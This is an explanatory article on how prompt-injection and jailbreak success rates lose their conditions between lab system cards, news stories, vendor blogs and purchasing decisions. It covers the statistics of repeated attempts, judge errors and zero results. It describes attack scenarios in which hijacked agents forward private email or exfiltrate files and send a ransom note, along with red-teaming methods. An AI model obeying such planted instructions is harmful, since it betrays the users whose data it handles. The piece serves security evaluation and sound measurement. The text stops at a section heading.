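# How AI robustness figures lose their conditions on the way from lab reports to purchasing decisions

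## What a robustness figure states, and the route it takes to a buyer

A robustness figure measures how often an AI system resists, or gives way to, deliberate attack. AI developers, usually called labs, publish these figures when they release a model, and security firms publish them about the labs' products. Typical figures are "0% attack success" and "95% of jailbreaks blocked". Many of those who rely on them had no part in the test, such as a bank deciding whether an AI program may read its customers' email or a hospital comparing two AI assistants for its staff.

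### The terms

Most published figures concern one of two attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *jailbreak* as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on what a model will output (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). For example, someone who wants a working phishing email might ask for it as a prop in a short story.

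*Prompt injection* exploits the way an AI application joins text from different parties into one input. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page together, and cannot reliably tell which part carries authority. Vassilev and colleagues separate a direct form, which the user types, from an indirect form, which an attacker plants in material the system will read. Labs and the trade press mostly use "prompt injection" to mean the indirect form. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a simple example of an indirect attack. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user then asks an AI agent, a program that can act as well as answer, to summarise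 the inbox. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security non-profit OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to applications built on language models, which is one reason buyers ask for a robustness figure.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection, so a buyer can learn very little about resistance to one from a good result on the other.

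The usual unit for both is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed in a given test. If testers plant 100 hidden instructions and the agent obeys three, the rate is 3%. Some publishers instead report the 97% that failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates count attack goals rather than individual attempts. The tester tries many times for the same goal and records one success if any try works. Tests of agents can likewise report a per-attempt rate, the share of all tries that succeed, or a per-scenario rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. Anthropic publishes both, and they can differ greatly. In one of its tests, the attacker succeeded on 0.07% of attempts and in 2 of the 14 scenarios.

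A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can touch. One example is a stranger who can send the user an email but cannot see what the agent does with it. An attack is *adaptive* if the attacker can see the agent's behaviour, revise the message and try again. A *transferred* attack is one developed against one model and tried unchanged on another. For its browser test, Anthropic generated attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and ran them on newer models.

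The *attack budget* is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and skill available to the attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that random search with their toolkit cost about $58 for each broadly effective jailbreak it found in the model Grok 4.5. The number of such jailbreaks rose from 63 to 385 when experts steered the search. Differences in budget are easy to overlook because two tests can match in every other respect. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that researchers who adopt the same prompts and scoring still tend to leave each attack with its original search settings.

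The *test set* is the collection of scenarios or prompts used to measure the figure, such as 40 coding tasks with an injected instruction in each. Its contents need checking, because Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts.

The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, for example a script that checks whether an email left the account. The choice of judge can greatly change the success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack when the judge was a search for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when it was a language model with a scoring guide.

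*Safeguards* are protections that a developer adds around a model. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Other safeguards scan each web page or email for planted instructions before the model acts on it. A system's *configuration* includes which safeguards are on and settings such as whether the model reasons at length before answering, so the same model with its safeguards off is a different system for testing purposes.

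### The full form of a claim

Stated in full, a robustness figure gives the rate at which attacks on a system succeeded, along with the system's version and configuration, the attacker, the number of attempts the attacker had, the scenarios tested, the judge that scored the results, and the date of the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why these conditions are part of the claim rather than background to it. A measured rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until somebody has fixed what counts as success, which goals the attacker might pursue, and what resources and information the attacker has.

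A few short sentences can state many of the conditions behind a robustness figure. Anthropic does this under one of its charts, stating that the attacker was adaptive, that it had 100 attempts per environment, and that the percentage is a share of the attacks each model encountered.

An invented example shows what each condition contributes. Suppose a company sells an email agent called Tern, and its report contains this passage:

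> In March 2026, outside testers attacked Tern 2.1 by email with its message filter on, and 1% of their attempts succeeded. They made 50 attempts at each of 40 inbox-summary tasks and could revise each message after seeing the model's response. A program counted an attempt as a success if a private message left the account.

That makes 2,000 attempts and 20 successes. Suppose also that the successes fell in 8 of the 40 tasks.

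Without the date, the claim also covers today, but attackers may have learned new methods since March, and the company may have changed the filter.

If the judge is left out, a reader cannot tell what "gave way" means. Perhaps a private message left the account, or perhaps the agent only drafted one and stopped. The 1% may or may not include such near misses.

Delete the tasks, and the claim extends to everything Tern does, including opening attachments and booking travel, which nobody tested.

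Delete the number of attempts, and 1% starts to look like the chance that a determined attacker gets in. In the test, an attacker with 50 tries got through on 8 tasks out of 40, which is 20%. (The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains how far apart the two rates can be.)

If the description of the attacker is dropped, the claim also covers a company insider who knows exactly how the filter works. The omission can hurt Tern too, because its testers were free to adapt, yet it appears equal to a rival that scored 1% against a list of last year's known attacks.

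If the filter is left out of the description, a customer who builds on the model alone gets a number that was measured on a different product. If the version is also left out, the number appears to cover Tern 3 as well. If the model's name is then dropped and the attack success rate is restated as the share of attacks blocked, the claim becomes "AI email agents block 99% of attacks".

Nobody altered the measurement along the way, and most of the shortened versions would pass a fact-check against the original report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about jailbreak research, where studies usually report one rate for one variant of an attack, which is incomplete rather than wrong. The last version of the Tern claim is worse than incomplete because it describes a whole class of products when the test covered only one.

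### From the lab to the contract

A figure usually passes through several documents before it affects a purchase, and a different group of people writes each one.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or system card | Researchers at a lab, university or security firm | Other researchers, specialist reporters |
| News story or blog post | Reporters and independent commentators | Security managers, investors, the public |
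| Course or summary | Teachers and trainers | Students, staff in training |
| Sales material | A vendor's marketing team, often for a product built on another company's model | Prospective buyers |
| Audit report | An outside assessor, often one the vendor pays | Compliance officers, the buyer's risk team |
| Scoring sheet | The buyer's security or purchasing staff | The managers who choose |
| Contract | Lawyers on both sides | Both parties, and a court if they fall out |

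The documents differ greatly in how much detail they have room for. The technology news site VentureBeat counted 244 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes buyers seeing a security score in a vendor's slides as a percentage or as a green tick, which has no room for the number of attempts.

The later documents can keep a figure's conditions. VentureBeat published a comparison grid for security teams to send to vendors, with rows for the test set, the kinds of environment tested and the unit of the headline figure. It also advised buyers to add two clauses to their request for proposals (the document that sets out a buyer's requirements), requiring that the vendor tested with an adaptive attacker and that somebody outside the company tried to break the system. Its other advice was to get written confirmation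 of which published number applies to the product they will run.

Official vocabulary spreads in a similar way. In a presentation on the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev said the taxonomy should make it easier to build things such as compliance-checking products and university courses. Shared terms help, but a course can include a correct definition of "attack success rate" and still give a rate without its threat model.

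Figures usually follow the order in the table, but they often skip steps. VentureBeat's grid, for example, goes from a news site straight to a scoring sheet. Sometimes a claim has no number from the start. In July 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The quotation gives no rate or conditions. It does point to the page of the system card that has them, but a reader who copies only the quotation into a slide leaves them out.

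### Omitted, replaced and joined

Conditions can go missing in three different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way a figure loses its conditions is omission, as in the Tern example. Value the Markets' *Understanding the Risks and Vulnerabilities of Claude Opus 4.8* presents a 31.5% rate for that one model as the rate "for browser-based agents", though the title does name the model. Omission is common but avoidable, even in a news story. VentureBeat opened an article on Claude Opus 4.6 with a 0% rate and put the coding environment, the 200 attempts and the absence of safeguards in the same sentence.

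Sometimes a figure carries a wrong condition, which is harder to catch than a missing one because the claim still looks complete. This can happen at the very start of the route. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for Anthropic, discovered that it had labelled some runs in earlier system cards "without thinking" when the models had been reasoning before they answered. A default setting had changed, and the testers had not set the option explicitly. Anthropic disclosed the error and printed corrected results in September 2026. Until then, anyone who copied those figures with all their stated conditions also copied the wrong label. Further along the route, a buyer makes the same kind of error by applying a rate for a finished product, with its full set of safeguards, to the bare model.

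Figures from different tests can also be presented side by side as though they used the same scale. VentureBeat gives the example of OpenAI's 0.963 and Anthropic's 31.5%. OpenAI's number is a robustness score against already known attacks, where higher is better. Anthropic's is an attack success rate in a browser, where lower is better. The two can't be compared directly, even if each is reported with accurate conditions. Researchers also make such comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method could pick the best of 392 responses per request, while the older method had only one. They liken this to comparing two medical treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

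This happens to both reassuring and alarming figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is a very broad headline for a 0% result from 129 test scenarios. The security vendor PromptArmor uses high rates to promote its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, advertising leading attack success rates against models from every provider.

Anthropic's card of September 2026 reports attack success rates of 0% and 90.93% for Claude Opus 5 in two different tests. The 0% comes from browser tasks with the strongest safeguards on, against attacks carried over from an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. The 90.93% comes from coding tasks without the scanner for planted instructions, against an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. If only the model's name accompanies a figure, the model could appear either immune to prompt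 injection or nearly defenceless, depending on which figure is quoted.

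## How the test conditions determine the number

The 0% and 90.93% results for Claude Opus 5 come from tests that differ in nearly every condition, so comparing them doesn't show how much any single condition matters. Some other published tests vary only the number of attempts or only the safeguards, so their results do show the effect of that one condition.

### What a rate estimates

If testers make 100 attacks and 40 succeed, the 40% success rate describes those 100 attacks. A buyer needs to predict how often future attacks will succeed, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate. What it estimates depends on the success criteria, the attackers' goals and the conditions of attack.

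A test only approximates the conditions it is meant to represent. The judge's verdicts stand in for the success criteria and are sometimes wrong. A list of perhaps a hundred prompts stands in for everything attackers might want, and the testers' methods stand in for those of real attackers. Two figures may estimate different probabilities, in which case more careful measurement would not make them comparable. They may also estimate the same probability, with one test measuring it badly.

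Changing the attacker can greatly change the result. In January 2025, NIST's *Technical Blog* described tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it with AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

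Anthropic saw the same effect when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. At first, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, Shade, found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, this version broke Opus 4.8 in more than half of the scenarios when the safeguards were off. If testing had stopped with the first version, Anthropic could have accurately reported a success rate close to 0% for that test.

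### Repeated attempts

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 98% chance in 392.

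The last of those numbers comes from the comparison between 0.89 and 0.31 that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Both rates are for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, keeps the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge assessed it. The older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searched over 500 steps for a string of characters to add to the prompt, then generated one response.

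A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would therefore almost always count as a success for the newer method and almost never for the older one. The newer method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the older method 392 chances, using strings from different steps of its search.

A rerun of the experiment collected 49 responses for each prompt at each setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with randomness. More random settings lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above, which makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely on those prompts.

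Simply repeating a prompt can be a strong attack. An earlier evaluation gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per prompt, but gave the baseline, the unmodified prompt, only one. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88, with most of the others below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each, at a very random setting, and 83% of them produced at least one response that counted as a success. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger, because this prompt set includes the question about dating apps. It does show that a jailbreak tested with 50 tries has to beat 50 tries of the unmodified prompt.

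### Where the formula breaks down

The formula fails to convert a one-attempt rate into a 200-attempt rate, as Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 shows. The trained version of Shade attacked several Claude models in the same 40 coding scenarios, and the card gives the success rate for one attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The fourth column of the table below gives the share that the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate. The table includes only models that reasoned before answering, because those results are safer to use. Gray Swan later found that it had mislabelled some runs in earlier cards as "without thinking".

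| Model | Safeguards | One attempt | 200 attempts, predicted | 200 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 7.03% | over 99.9% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 2.09% | 98.5% | 37.5% (15 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 2.34% | 99.1% | 60.0% (24 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On | 0.43% | 58% | 25.0% (10 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 12.71% | over 99.9% | 90.0% (36 of 40) |
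| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 2.99% | 99.8% | 80.0% (32 of 40) |

With Opus 4.8's safeguards off, 17 of the 40 scenarios survived 200 attempts. If every attempt had a 7.03% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of any given scenario surviving would be about one in two million. Shade revises its attacks as it goes, so its attempts aren't strictly independent, but learning should make later attempts more successful and raise the measured rate.

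This happens because the successes cluster in some of the scenarios. A system that failed 12.2% of the time in 23 scenarios and never in the other 17 would average 7% per attempt, and after 200 attempts the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 23 weak scenarios and none of the rest. These results nearly match the published figures. The real scenarios probably vary more smoothly than this, but their success rates must differ to some degree. For a buyer, 7% is therefore likely to be too low for some tasks and too high for others, and neither headline rate shows which.

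Clustering can also reverse a ranking. With safeguards off, an attacker with one attempt succeeds three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeds against Opus 4.7 in one more of the 40 scenarios than against Opus 4.8. That difference is too small to show that Opus 4.7 is weaker, but Opus 4.7 no longer has the large advantage it had at one attempt.

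Jailbreak success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests. A model trained to write adversarial text did better than a crude method that randomly alters letters and capitals when each had one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the crude method was ahead, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

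They replace the single *p* in the formula with a separate probability for each request, assumed to follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a low α means that many requests have a very close to zero chance of being broken on any one attempt. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken, whereas almost none would remain under the simple formula.

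This approach used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A cruder method applied the simple formula to each request's own observed rate and was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low partly because it gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts. Making the same kind of prediction for Anthropic's test would require the number of successes in each scenario, which the two columns of percentages don't include.

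In NIST's agent tests, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, where the simple formula would again predict practically 100%. The rate depended on the task. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script. They succeeded much less often with an elaborate task in which the agent had to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note, but that would do far more damage than a stray email. The average gives all five tasks the same weight, regardless of the damage each would do.

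### Small tests

Anthropic also ran Shade on agents that operate a computer through its screen, in a test with only 14 cases. Each case changes the 200-attempt rate by 7.1 percentage points, so the rate can be 50.0% or 57.1% but nothing in between.

With reasoning on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 50.0% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. According to a footnote in the card, a single case accounts for the increase. In that case, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards and succeeded once in 200 with them. That one success raised the headline rate by seven points, and Anthropic reports no statistically significant change. Over the same two tests, the one-attempt rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. Accurate figures from the same row could therefore be used to argue either that the safeguards help or that they make matters worse.

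The uncertainty in the 50% figure depends on whether it describes only the 14 cases tested or the wider population of similar cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it also applies to attacks. If only these 14 cases matter, repeating the attacks will give a quite precise answer. If they are a sample of the computer tasks a customer might run, the standard 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 14 is 23% to 77%. More attempts on the same cases do little to narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from untested cases.

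Comparisons between products also become less reliable. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces that work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the items in a test without differing significantly on the wider population of items. It also describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, the models' results varied less between tries at the same question and more between questions. In an attack test, that difference would produce different attack success rates after 200 attempts, even though the one-attempt averages matched.

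### Errors by the judge

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that the true share of successful attacks is α (a different quantity from the α in the scaling rule above). The judge recognises some fraction of the real successes, its true positive rate or TPR. It also wrongly flags some fraction of the failures, its false positive rate or FPR. Real successes make up α of all the responses and contribute TPR × α to the reported rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR × (1 − α). On average, then, the attack success rate that testers report is:

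E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, A and B. Attacks actually succeed half the time against each, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the figures imply that it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on A's responses, while on B's it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

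- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks considerably less safe than A. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so publishing it wouldn't reveal the problem. Publishing both error rates for each system would reveal it, and a reader could then correct the reported rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR. For A, that gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true rate.

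Chouldechova and colleagues collect real cases of the same problem. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often misclassified as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of that team's comparisons, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

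False positives distort low success rates the most. If no attack succeeds, α is zero and the formula reduces to the FPR, so with a judge that wrongly flags 2% of responses, the measured success rate will be 2%. Repeated attempts make this worse. By the same calculation as before, a judge with a 1% false positive rate has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses, if its mistakes are independent.

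*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. Its researchers attacked four open models and had people label more than 6,000 of the responses. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In the paper's main example, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for responses that the judge had wrongly flagged. The paper describes automated judges as only slightly better than a coin flip in such tests. That assessment leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, because people labelled only responses that a first automated judge had already flagged as harmful. For the same reason, the correction removes false alarms but can't add back real successes that the first judge missed.

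When a script can check the outcome of an agent test, judging is easier because no one has to decide how harmful a piece of text is.

### What zero successes allow

A result of zero needs a margin of error as much as any other low figure, though it may not seem to. A system that fails once in a thousand attempts will usually show no failures in a test of 100. A useful margin shows how high the true failure rate could be without making a result of zero surprising.

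If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but the smallest tests, this limit is close to 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut medical statisticians call the rule of three. Zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. With zero successes in 520 trials, the limit falls to 0.57%, or about one in 174.

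Deciding what counts as a trial is hard. In the coding test, Shade never succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, when that model reasoned before answering. Shade made 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.04% if each attempt counts as a trial, but 7.2% if each scenario does.

The lower limit isn't justified, because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent trials. If a model reliably detects the trick in one scenario, the 200th failed attempt adds very little information to the first 199, and none about scenarios the testers left out. The 7.2% limit applies instead to the share of similar scenarios in which this attacker would succeed within 200 attempts. That limit also assumes the 40 scenarios are a random sample of such scenarios, which is generous.

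Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research to tests whose items come in families, such as prompts written from one template. The correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur offers this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering directly to calculate formal limits.

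The unit of counting causes problems even when the result isn't zero. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card counts prompts. Users receive responses, and readers can't calculate from the card what share of those were harmful.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

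Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, then calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a system has some elevated rate of harmful responses or half that rate. A clean result is more likely if the rate is the lower one, so it shifts the odds in that direction. The size of the shift depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. The third column uses Kaur's formula, starting from even odds between the two possibilities.

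| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean result | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49% | 46,049 |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence for the safer possibility, because a system with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful responses in 520. Even one harmful response would favour the safer possibility, since it is still fewer than expected. Kaur uses this case to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

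In the bottom row, the clean result is nearly worthless because the test would almost certainly have come out clean whether or not the rate was elevated. It moves the reader only from 50% to 49%. Larger tests help only up to a point. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can afford, a clean result can't halve the odds of an elevated rate once that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that are both very rare and catastrophic.

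These results rest on strong assumptions. The prompts must be approximately independent, and the scoring rule must stay fixed. The harm rates are assumed because published estimates for leading models are scarce. Most importantly, the calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. A clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in real use unless there is reason to think that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Kaur compared about 9,000 real user queries with AdvBench and another common benchmark and found that the queries looked quite different from the benchmark prompts, although ordinary queries are a poor guide to what attackers send.

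Kaur counts an adaptive attack campaign by one expert as a single trial, however many messages it includes, because each message builds on the last. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. If an attacker would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. In the second row of the table, that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. A failed campaign provides no evidence if the attacker breaks weak and strong systems equally often.

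To interpret a zero, a buyer needs to know how the same attacker fared against a system known to be vulnerable. Shade scored zero against Mythos Preview, while the same version broke Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan had used Sonnet 4.6, among other models, to train Shade, so Shade may be more effective against that model.

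## News and blogs: the 31.5% and 0% browser figures

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026. By June 2, a technology news site, an investment site and a security vendor's blog had all repeated one number from it, a 31.5% success rate for prompt injection in a web browser. Each kept different parts of the test's description and got at least one detail wrong.

### The eight browser results

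The test covers products in which Claude operates a web browser, such as the Claude in Chrome extension. Anthropic introduced it alongside Claude Opus 4.5 and has replaced the attacks as newer models became better at resisting them. Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of the previous set. For the new set, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack a system to help its developer find weaknesses. It then selected 129 web environments that it had not used to train the tested models. In each environment, software inserts hostile text into a page, which the model receives as a screenshot or as text. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

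These are the results for Opus 4.8:

| | Safeguards off: environments broken | Safeguards off: successful attempts | Safeguards on: environments broken | Safeguards on: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 62.8% | 31.5% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning off | 46.5% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All eight figures are accurate results for one model in one test. The 31.5% figure comes from turning safeguards off, leaving reasoning on, and counting attempts rather than environments. Changing only one of these conditions gives 0.5% with safeguards on, 17.8% with reasoning off, or 62.8% when counting environments.

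In its text below the table, Anthropic mentions only the results with safeguards on, so the 31.5% appears only in the table. VentureBeat, by contrast, built its story around that figure, under the headline "Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". It did not simply pick the most alarming number, since the table shows 62.8% beside it. Results without safeguards are useful for comparing models. They are also the closest the card comes to describing what developers get when they build their own products on the model through the API, which doesn't include Anthropic's product safeguards.

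The headline is still misleading about the product. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Cowork, one of the two browser products named in VentureBeat's article, never runs without safeguards, so its users would never have had the configuration that produced the 31.5% figure.

The percentages also have an unusual denominator. Anthropic reports successes as a share of the injections that the model viewed, because models take different routes through a website and some may never open the page that contains the attack. But beneath the table, Anthropic describes the per-attempt rate as covering all individual attempts, and VentureBeat's definition follows that wording. If a model missed many of the pages that contained attacks, the two definitions would give quite different rates.

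As in the coding test, the successful attacks behind the 31.5% figure were clustered. Roughly half of the attempts succeeded in the 81 environments that the attackers broke, and none succeeded in the other 48, so the figure does not mean that about one attack in three works in every environment.

### An attacker who "adapted in real time"

VentureBeat kept most of the conditions. It defined both units, gave the number of environments and attempts, and stated that safeguards were off and reasoning was on. It also warned buyers not to accept the 0.5% figure for a product they build through the API.

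Its main error was to describe the attacker as one that "adapted in real time". According to Anthropic, the red-teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and those attacks were then transferred to the other models. Anthropic adds that the attacks may therefore miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

The card's layout makes this an easy mistake. The browser results come under a heading about adaptive attackers, and the introduction there describes adversaries who interact with the model directly and refine their attacks. The sentence about Opus 4.7 comes only after the table. Anthropic also ran a live one-week bug bounty, with prizes for red-teamers who successfully attacked Opus 4.8 and other models. Four of its 12 scenarios involved browsers, but the 31.5% comes from the separate browser test.

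NIST's agent tests showed that attacks developed against the target itself can succeed far more often than other attacks. If readers believe the attackers had adapted to Opus 4.8, they may take 31.5% as close to the worst case. They may also trust the 0.5% too much, because a live attacker might have exceeded both rates. The number in VentureBeat's headline would not satisfy the clause on adaptive attackers that VentureBeat recommends to buyers.

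The same condition weakens the trend VentureBeat reported from the table, in which the rate without safeguards falls with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7, at 40.0%, faced attacks that people had designed to beat it. Because Opus 4.8 did not, part of its apparent improvement may come from which model the attacks targeted. With one attempt and no safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in both the coding and the computer-use tests.

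Later results don't fit the trend either. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate in the May table, at 5.9%. In July, Anthropic reported 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test. Yet when Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A good result on one set of attacks evidently doesn't guarantee one on another.

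VentureBeat also attributed too much to the browser. After giving the 7.03% rate for coding, it described moving "the same class of attack" into a browser, where the rate was 31.5%. But the coding attacks came from Gray Swan's automated tool, while the browser attacks came from human red-teamers. The gap could reflect the attackers, the scenarios or the browser itself.

### From the news story to the vendor's blog

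The next day, AgentShield, a company that sells a prompt injection detector, posted *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, a blog post based on VentureBeat's article. The post correctly reported that the 31.5% came from a browser test without safeguards. It also repeated the warning that developers who use the API can't assume they will get the 0.5%, but it changed other details.

For the coding test, AgentShield gave rates of "7.03% on a single attempt, 2.09% under adaptive attack". Both are single-attempt rates, and the second is lower because the safeguards were on. The mistake makes a persistent attacker look less dangerous than one who tries once, but the 200-attempt rates in the same test were far higher.

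AgentShield also turned VentureBeat's phrase about the same class of attack into a stronger claim. It wrote that the differences between Anthropic's figures were "intrinsic to the surface, not to the methodology", where "surface" means the setting in which the agent works. The tests can't show this because they differed in their attackers, scenarios and number of attempts.

AgentShield's grid also places a condition from one test beside the result of another. VentureBeat's longer comparison grid had a row showing whether each lab reported results for repeated attempts. Anthropic's entry included 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a tool-use benchmark that reuses successful attacks from an earlier competition. AgentShield's grid lists "1, 10, 100 attempts" under the heading "Adaptive attacker?", in the same row as the 31.5%. A reader would reasonably conclude that an adaptive attacker had up to 100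 attempts in the browser test, which actually used transferred attacks and ten attempts.

The post contradicts itself about the safeguards. It begins by explaining that they were off, but ends by saying that Anthropic had shown "what 31.5% looks like with their own classifier in front". Someone who copied the closing lines would attribute the unprotected rate to the protected product. The error favours a company that sells a classifier, though the accurate opening suggests it was careless more than deliberate.

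AgentShield then reports an F1 of 0.921 for its own detector across six public datasets. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, so it can't be compared with any of Anthropic's attack success rates.

### How 0.5% became "about 1%"

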